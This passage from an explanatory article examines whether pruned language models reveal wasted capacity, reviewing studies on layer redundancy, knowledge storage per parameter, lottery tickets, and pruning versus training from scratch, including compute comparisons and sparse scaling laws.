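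This result makes it harder to call removable layers surplus. The model stayed the same size but performed better and became harder to prune. Its deep layers had contributed little because of how the model was built and trained, and they became useful once the researchers changed that.

LayerNorm Scaling seems to be only a partial remedy. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that models make more use of their depth when engineers start with a shallow model and add layers during training, even in models that already use LayerNorm Scaling. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares designs at up to 512 layers. With a shared learning rate, models using LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Under ordinary Pre-LN, the standard design, adding layers lowered the loss until 256 layers, well beyond the 32 to 80 layers of the models that Gromov and colleagues pruned. Models using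 a new way of combining layers improved almost throughout, although the 512-layer result rests on a single run.

### What the later layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, offer a different account, based on what the layers compute. They skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on later layers and on the model's predictions. Skipping a layer in the second half while the model read the earlier part of a text barely affected its predictions for the rest. But skipping the same layer at the current position affected the next prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that the first half of the layers gathers and combines information, and the second half mainly adjusts next-token probabilities.

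A larger model might do the same things as a smaller one in more steps. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside Qwen 2.5 14B from those inside Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as they would if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. The models also did not rely more on later layers for harder mathematics problems. Many of these measurements come from only ten GSM8K problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, but warns that its measures are somewhat unstable.

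This account fits most of Gromov and colleagues' results. Removing layers that fine-tune probabilities should raise the loss on ordinary text but often leave the best of four options ranked first. GSM8K scores could fall sooner because errors accumulate over a long solution. However, MMLU accuracy stayed flat even when the pruned Llama 2 70B had to write out its reasoning before answering. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the intact model scored about 43% in that format, compared with 69% without written reasoning.

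Csordás and colleagues suggest that using half the layers for such adjustments is wasteful, since most users need only the few most likely tokens. But small adjustments can add up, and across 132 open models the researchers found that deeper ones generally performed better, even after accounting for other differences related to size.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If 40 layers each contributed an estimate with independent errors of the same size, removing one would raise the squared error of the average by about 2.6%, which few benchmarks would detect, but removing 20 would double it. Each layer would look redundant when tested alone, even though the model needs many of them.

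### Larger models tolerate deeper cuts

Redundancy also varies with a model's size. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned four Qwen3 models with the same method. Like Compresso, it learns a mask for every attention head and feed-forward channel, but it trains nothing else and uses only about 30 million tokens. The masks can also rescale the parts that remain.

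The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, then accuracy on one of them, MathQA, a set of math word problems. The percentages are the shares of heads and channels removed. The second column is Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens divided by the number of parameters.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Average: parent | 20% cut | 50% cut | MathQA: parent | 20% cut | 50% cut |
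|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1,100 | 72.12 | 71.09 | 66.48 | 58.32 | 52.26 | 37.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,600 | 71.61 | 70.67 | 58.49 | 56.85 | 50.32 | 28.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 68.04 | 65.89 | 51.82 | 49.45 | 42.81 | 24.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9,000 | 65.38 | 62.99 | 47.63 | 46.50 | 38.36 | 23.28 |

After the 50% cut, the largest model lost 5.6 points on average and the smallest lost 17.8. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are much more redundant.

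The difference is less clear after the 20% cut, when every model lost six to eight points on MathQA. That benchmark accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen3-32B's total loss across all nine benchmarks. The largest model therefore seems to have had plenty of redundancy for questions about science or common sense, but not much more than the others for mathematics.

After the 50% cut, Qwen3-32B still had about 16 billion parameters but scored lower on average than the intact Qwen3-8B, so half of its parameters were not simply redundant either. Retraining the remaining weights would probably have narrowed the gap.

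Larger models were also easier to prune in other experiments. In *GPTailor*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2025) kept 97.3% of Llama 2 13B's performance after removing 24.6% of its parameters, but only 92.2% of Llama 2 7B's after removing 27.1%. The smaller model had the larger cut, though, and the method isn't pure pruning because it borrows layers from fine-tuned variants of each model. Sun, Song and colleagues found that larger models could lose more layers without a significant drop in performance.

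Size may not be the cause, however. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about eight times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion-parameter one (see table), which could have made each of its parameters more important. Gromov and colleagues raise this possibility for their own smaller models, but also suggest that a deeper model can lose more layers without much harm simply because it has more. Their thresholds differ more between model families than within the Llama 2 family, so size is not the only influence.

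*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varies the number of layers while holding the width fixed, and finds that individual layers were less useful and more redundant in the deeper models. This is evidence that depth itself matters, and that a model's size affects layer pruning. It is weaker evidence about heads and channels, which Huang and colleagues removed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of training length by taking copies of one model saved at different points in its training and pruning them all by the same amount. Xu and colleagues come fairly close to this. They pruned an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on about 75 times as many tokens. However, the two original models were also trained on different data, and the researchers compared the pruned models over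 up to 500 billion tokens of retraining, by which point the effects of pruning and retraining are hard to separate.

### How many facts a parameter can hold

A more direct way to ask whether a model has spare room is to measure how much knowledge it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. For each person, they chose a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100, an employer from 263 and a pronoun from two. The information in these choices is

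log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits.

Researchers estimated how many bits each model had learned by comparing its accuracy with the total information in the biographies, including the names. Models of many sizes and shapes learned about 2 bits per parameter, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of nearly 4 million people.

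When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. This is controlled evidence that longer training can store more information in the same parameters. It makes it more plausible that training length explains the Qwen3 results, though Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage and did not prune anything.

Under such a limit, if an 8-billion-parameter model holds 16 billion bits of facts, a version pruned to 4 billion parameters can hold only 8 billion bits, and no recovery training can preserve the rest. If the original holds only 5 billion bits, the pruned version could in principle keep them all.

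Real models may well store less than the limit, because many facts appear fewer than 100 times in a training set and useless text reduces how much a model learns from the rest. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Some of a model's spare capacity may therefore reflect poor training data.

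The experiments also distinguish excess precision from excess weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce the knowledge a model could hold, but using 4 bits reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model can therefore store every weight more precisely than it needs to and still need all of its weights.

Removing an expert from a mixture-of-experts model may delete facts that no other expert holds, even if that expert seldom runs. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity to store knowledge was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size.

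Later measurements have produced different constants. Morris and colleagues found 3.6 bits per parameter, which is higher than 2, but they counted memorised random tokens, which a model need not be able to use to answer a question. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for random data in much smaller transformers, and describes this as what those models achieved, not an upper limit. The figure depends on the architecture, the training and what counts as stored, so nobody can use it to calculate exactly how far a commercial model could shrink.

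### Rare facts in real models

Evidence from real models suggests that rare knowledge depends on parameter count in a way that many other abilities do not. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some at the hardest level require the model to name the research field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and one real paper, system or other detail connected with them. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

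Newer models answered Li's factual questions no better than older ones of the same size. General benchmark performance per parameter has risen quickly. According to one widely cited trend, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. If factual recall had kept pace, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

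Part of the link with size comes from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, reasoning that it was probably ambiguous. The stronger reference models are generally larger, so this filter favours questions on which size helps. Larger models may also have had more or better training data. Because the models were trained separately, the comparison does not show what pruning would do to any one of them.

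*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) tested how well pruned language models still represented words' parts of speech. With up to 60% of the weights removed, results for words that were rare in both the pretraining text and the test's training data held up about as well as results for words that were rare only in the test's training data. At 70%, results for words that were rare in both worsened more. This suggests that heavy pruning removes memorised details of uncommon words while leaving general patterns fairly intact.

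### Waste or unmeasured capacity

The evidence that trained language models waste capacity comes mainly from their layers. Llama 2 70B can lose nearly half its layers and keep most of its MMLU accuracy, and the search method TALE finds layers whose removal raises a benchmark score. The success of LayerNorm Scaling is stronger evidence, because it shows that models of the same size could have learned more. Pruning experiments alone cannot show this, since a removed layer might have been doing something that the tests missed.

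Pruning may remove capacity that standard benchmarks don't measure, since performance drops as soon as the tests become more demanding. The loss on web text rises from the first cut, and factual recall suffers earlier than reading comprehension. MMLU is poorly suited to detecting this damage because it tests whether a model can recognise answers to questions that many sources cover, so a model could lose facts about thousands of minor researchers without its score falling.

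A model can have spare capacity and still lose obscure facts when it is pruned. The models that Jin and colleagues pruned had some spare capacity even for recall on TriviaQA. But TriviaQA mostly asks about widely documented facts, and the removed weights may have held more obscure ones. Testing a model and increasingly pruned versions of it on questions like Li's would help settle the matter. If recall of the rarest facts falls from the first cut while MMLU scores stay flat, the weights that seemed redundant were storing knowledge that MMLU does not test. If both stay flat, the model had spare capacity.

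## Whether the small model could have been trained directly

Even if a pruned model performs as well as its parent, the parent may have needed its extra parameters to learn. Researchers can test this by training a model of the same size and shape as the pruned one from random weights.

### Two answers from image recognition

Early pruning research suggested that small networks trained from scratch would do worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that some would do just as well if they started from the right weights. Their hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller one that can match its accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and searched for it as follows:

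1. Give the large network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, for example 20% of them.
4. Rewind every surviving weight to its saved initial value.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights in each of seven rounds leaves 21% of the original weights. In a 266,000-weight network that classifies handwritten digits, a ticket of this size (the pruned network reset to its original starting weights) reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, training took 2.5 times as long as with the ticket and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. In three small networks that classify photographs, the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

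The tickets outperformed the networks they were cut from, with no extra training. Developers of language models rarely publish this kind of matched comparison. However, these image networks, unlike Llama 3.1 8B, could fit all their training examples, so removing weights may have helped by reducing overfitting. The result may not apply to language models.

Finding a ticket also requires training the large network, often 15 times or more. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems. The experiments show that a small network can learn the task, but not that anyone could have found it without the large one. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. If so, the extra parameters help with learning even though most can be removed afterwards.

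In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) were more sceptical about the need for a large network. They took networks that other researchers had designed by pruning and trained them from new random weights. In one version, they used as many passes through the data as the parent network had been given. In the other they used more, up to twice as many on the ImageNet photographs, because each pass takes less computation in a smaller network. The table shows three of their ImageNet results.

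| Network and cut | Parent | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, same passes | From scratch, more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, channels | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| VGG-11, half the channels | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of single weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

For structured pruning, training the small network from scratch generally worked as well as pruning or better. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning was useful for the network shape it produced, not for the weights it kept. For VGG networks, an automatic pruning method found shapes that matched the accuracy of uniformly narrowed networks with a fifth as many parameters. For newer designs, the shapes it found were often no better than uniformly narrowed ones.

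Unstructured pruning still outperformed training from scratch on ImageNet. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that some later methods also did so, particularly those that adjust the weights and choose what to prune together.

Liu and colleagues also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis and found that the result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 80% of VGG-16's weights removed and a low learning rate, the network reached 92.75% accuracy from its original starting weights and 92.07% from new random ones. At the usual higher rate, both reached about 93.7%. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that random weights can work after cuts of up to 80%, but found that the original starting weights matter beyond that. By raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found winning tickets in VGG-19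 with as little as 1.5% of its weights.

### The same test on language models

Xu and colleagues extended this comparison to language models in June 2026. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens of web text, pruned it by half with six methods, and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models of the same shapes as the pruned ones from random weights, once on those 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion.

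Two of the six methods are new to this discussion. FLAP removes the channels whose inputs vary least, after allowing for the size of their weights. Sheared LLaMA learns which layers, heads and channels to remove while it trains the weights. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Method | Parts removed | From scratch, 50B tokens | Pruned, retrained on 50B | From scratch, 250B tokens |
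|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Heads and channels | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Mainly channels | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Single weights, fixed pattern | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Single weights, fixed pattern | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
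| SparseGPT | Single weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

When trained on the same 50 billion tokens, every pruned model scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher than a model of the same size trained from random weights. Inherited weights are therefore a much better starting point than random ones.

When the model trained from scratch also received the parent's 200 billion tokens, it beat both Minitron models but lost to the two models with unstructured cuts. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training can make up for the advantage of coarse pruning but not of fine pruning. The table only partly supports this, because FLAP and Sheared LLaMA make coarse cuts and still beat the model trained from scratch. About four-fifths of FLAP's lead comes from a single benchmark, BoolQ, but FLAP also had the lowest perplexity of all the pruned models.

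Several of these gaps are also too small to interpret. The researchers' standard errors for each benchmark imply a standard error of about 0.6 points in the difference between two averages, if the scores are independent. Wanda's 0.9-point lead is only one and a half times that, and each figure comes from a single training run. The leads at 50 billion tokens are much too large to be noise.

### Why fine cuts may keep an edge

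A pruned model and its counterpart trained from scratch have the same shape, so they can represent the same functions. If the pruned model still performs better, training from random weights has failed to reach a solution that the small model can represent.

Xu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this. One is that a network with a fixed pattern of zeros is hard to train from random weights, as the lottery ticket experiments suggest. The other is that the surviving weights hold knowledge that more training text doesn't easily replace. Unstructured pruning preserves more of this knowledge because every layer and channel survives. Before retraining, the Wanda model averaged 64.3, compared with 41.5 for Minitron's depth pruning and 33.5 (about chance) for its width pruning.

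If the first reason is the main one, the test is unfair to training from scratch, because an engineer who wanted a small model would normally train a dense one, with no weights fixed at zero. The best dense model with about as many parameters scored 67.5 after training on 250 billion tokens, only 0.6 points below the Wanda-pruned model. The sparse models trained "from scratch" also took their pattern of zeros from the trained parent, so they were not fully independent of it.

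### Deeper cuts

Xu and colleagues also varied how much of the model they pruned and compared models trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The table shows the pruned model's lead over the model trained from scratch.

| Share of parameters removed (nominal) | Layers removed | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

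The advantage over direct training disappears for depth pruning but not for width pruning. The largest depth cut leaves two of the parent's 32 layers, and about 70% of the remaining 1.5 billion parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so little of the parent's computation survives. The equivalent width cut keeps all 32 layers but makes them narrower.

Oddly, the width-pruned model with 62.5% removed had slightly lower perplexity on web text than the larger one with 50% removed (14.5 against 14.6). The 50% cut may have been a poor one, so we can't tell precisely from these figures how the advantage changes with the size of a width cut.

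The advantage also shrinks as training continues. With half the layers removed, the pruned model led by 10.9 points when both models had trained on 10 billion tokens, and by 0.8 points after 500 billion.

### Whether any pruned model beat its parent

The 8-billion-parameter parent averaged 68.6 on the same benchmarks. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, no pruned model matched it, although the one pruned with Wanda came within half a point. Five of the eight pruned models had lower perplexity than the parent on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model pruned with FLAP had the lowest, at 7.97, compared with 9.0 for the parent.

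With more retraining, some pruned models also beat the parent on accuracy. The FLAP model reached 69.6 after 250 billion tokens of retraining and 70.7 after 500 billion. By then it had trained on 700 billion tokens in total, compared with 200 billion for its parent. The researchers did not train the parent further for comparison.

The models trained from scratch suggest that the extra text explains much of this gain. The dense model with Minitron's narrower shape scored 68.5 after 500 billion tokens, almost matching the parent with little more than half as many parameters. At this level of performance on these tests, more training could largely make up for having fewer parameters.

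A better-trained parent was harder to beat. Xu and colleagues repeated the structured cuts on Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 74.0, and the best pruned versions reached 72.1 after 500 billion tokens of retraining. Meta had trained the parent on about 15 trillion tokens, so another 500 billion tokens of web text probably helped less.

### Equal tokens, unequal computation

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

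computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Minitron's width pruning at 50%, this gives:

| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the parent | 6 × 8.0 billion × 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| Retrain the pruned model | 6 × 4.5 billion × 50 billion | 1.35 × 10²¹ |
| Whole pruning pipeline | sum of the two | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Train from scratch on 250B tokens | 6 × 4.5 billion × 250 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ |

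Pruning and training from scratch both use 250 billion tokens, but pruning takes about 1.6 times as much computation because most of those tokens pass through the larger model. With the same computation, the small model could train from scratch on about 406 billion tokens. It was already 1.2 points ahead of the width-pruned model after 250 billion, so matching computation instead of tokens strengthens the case against width pruning.

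The calculation is different for unstructured pruning. Zeros save no computation on ordinary hardware, so equal tokens mean roughly equal computation.

If the parent already exists, the comparison can leave out the compute used to train it. Retraining the pruned model then takes as much compute as training from scratch on 50 billion tokens, and gives 66.3 instead of 59.9. Starting from Meta's model works better still. Its width-pruned version reached about 70 after 50 billion tokens, which is more than training from scratch achieved with ten times as many.

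*Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) found a similar reversal with image models. It compared pruning a fully trained model with pruning gradually during training from scratch. To reach the same quality with half the weights at zero, training from scratch took more than four times as much data as pruning the trained model, if the data used to train that model wasn't counted. When that data was included, training from scratch took only about a quarter as much.

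An engineer who has a good parent model is therefore usually better off pruning it. That doesn't show that the parent's size was necessary, because the parent had already been trained. By the same formula, Meta's training of the parent took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than 500 times as many as the retraining.

### A comparison that includes distillation

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from the South Korean telecoms company KT, describes a test that combines pruning with distillation, a step Xu and colleagues left out. KT was developing Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, a 2.3-billion-parameter model pruned in two stages from an 11.5-billion-parameter one. To check the method, it compared two 1.8-billion-parameter models, one trained from scratch and the other pruned and distilled. The table shows the results on four of the eight benchmarks.

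| Benchmark | From scratch | Pruned and distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.92 | 42.49 |
| AGIEval (admission and professional exams) | 18.59 | 19.55 |
| WinoGrande | 64.25 | 65.27 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 9.89 | 9.36 |

KT reports that the pruned and distilled model did better on most benchmarks and needed about 4.5 times less computation. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the inherited weights contributed, because only one of the models learned from a teacher. Separating the effect of the weights from that of distillation would require distilling the same teacher into a model with random initial weights.

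The large gain on MMLU may also exaggerate the difference between the models. The model trained from scratch scored barely above chance, so it may not have learned to handle the question format. The other three differences are about a point or less, and the pruned model was slightly worse at factual recall.

The saving also depends on how KT counts the teacher's compute. Its published figure for Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, 4.57 × 10²¹ operations, excludes the teacher. Training the 11.5-billion-parameter parent took 1.74 × 10²³ operations, about 38 times as many. KT doesn't specify whether the 4.5-fold saving in the smaller experiment also excludes the teacher.

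### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. A widely used one, known as Chinchilla, is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so a small model eventually reaches a limit set by its size.

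Frantar and colleagues extended this formula to models with some weights at zero. If S is the share of zeros and N counts only the other weights, then

L = [a(1 − S)^b + c] / N^α + (d/D)^β + E.

The letters are again constants, with different values. Sparsity changes only the size term, by a factor that is the same for models of every size. In the language experiments, a model with 50% of its weights at zero performed like a dense model with 1.59 times its number of non-zero weights. This multiple was 2.16 at 75% zeros and 2.63 at 87.5%.

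Under this law, an 8-billion-parameter model pruned to 4 billion non-zero weights would perform like a dense model with 6.4 billion parameters. Pruned to 2 billion, it would perform like one with 4.3 billion. The removed weights had contributed somewhat to performance, but the remaining ones perform better than the same number in a dense model, partly because the pattern of zeros also carries information.

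Removing layers or channels gives no such advantage, because the result is an ordinary dense model. This may be why training from scratch caught up with Minitron's pruned models more easily than with models produced by unstructured pruning.

Larger models have also been found to tolerate deeper cuts. Since sparsity has the same proportional effect at every size under the law, Frantar and colleagues suspect that large trained models are more robust to sudden damage, not inherently easier to make sparse. They fitted the language version of the law to models with at most 85 million non-zero weights, but it also predicted the loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model pruned by 75% fairly well.

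*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler rule for models pruned during training. The method trains the full model for the first quarter of the computation, gradually removes weights over the next half, and trains what remains for the last quarter. The original Chinchilla formula still predicts the final loss if N is the average number of parameters over training.

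For example, suppose a model starts with 8 billion parameters, shrinks steadily to 4 billion over the middle half of training, and then stays there. It averages 6 billion parameters over training, so it should match a dense 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. In principle, the two also need the same computation, but the pruned one ends up a third smaller. Jin and colleagues only masked the removed weights, so pruning did not reduce the computation in their runs. Most of their models started with between 58 million and 468 million parameters, and they confirmed the pattern with some above 1 billion.

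On this account, the larger starting size helps the final model. A dense 4-billion-parameter model of the same final size would do worse if trained on the same text. It could use the computation it saves to train on 1.5 times as much text, but extra text helps less the longer a model has trained. This fits Frantar and colleagues' finding that the best level of sparsity rises with the length of training. If hardware could skip the zeros during training, starting with twice as many weights and removing half would become worthwhile for their language models at less than three times the training length that Chinchilla recommends for a dense model. If hardware could not skip the zeros, it would become worthwhile at about 70 times the recommended length.
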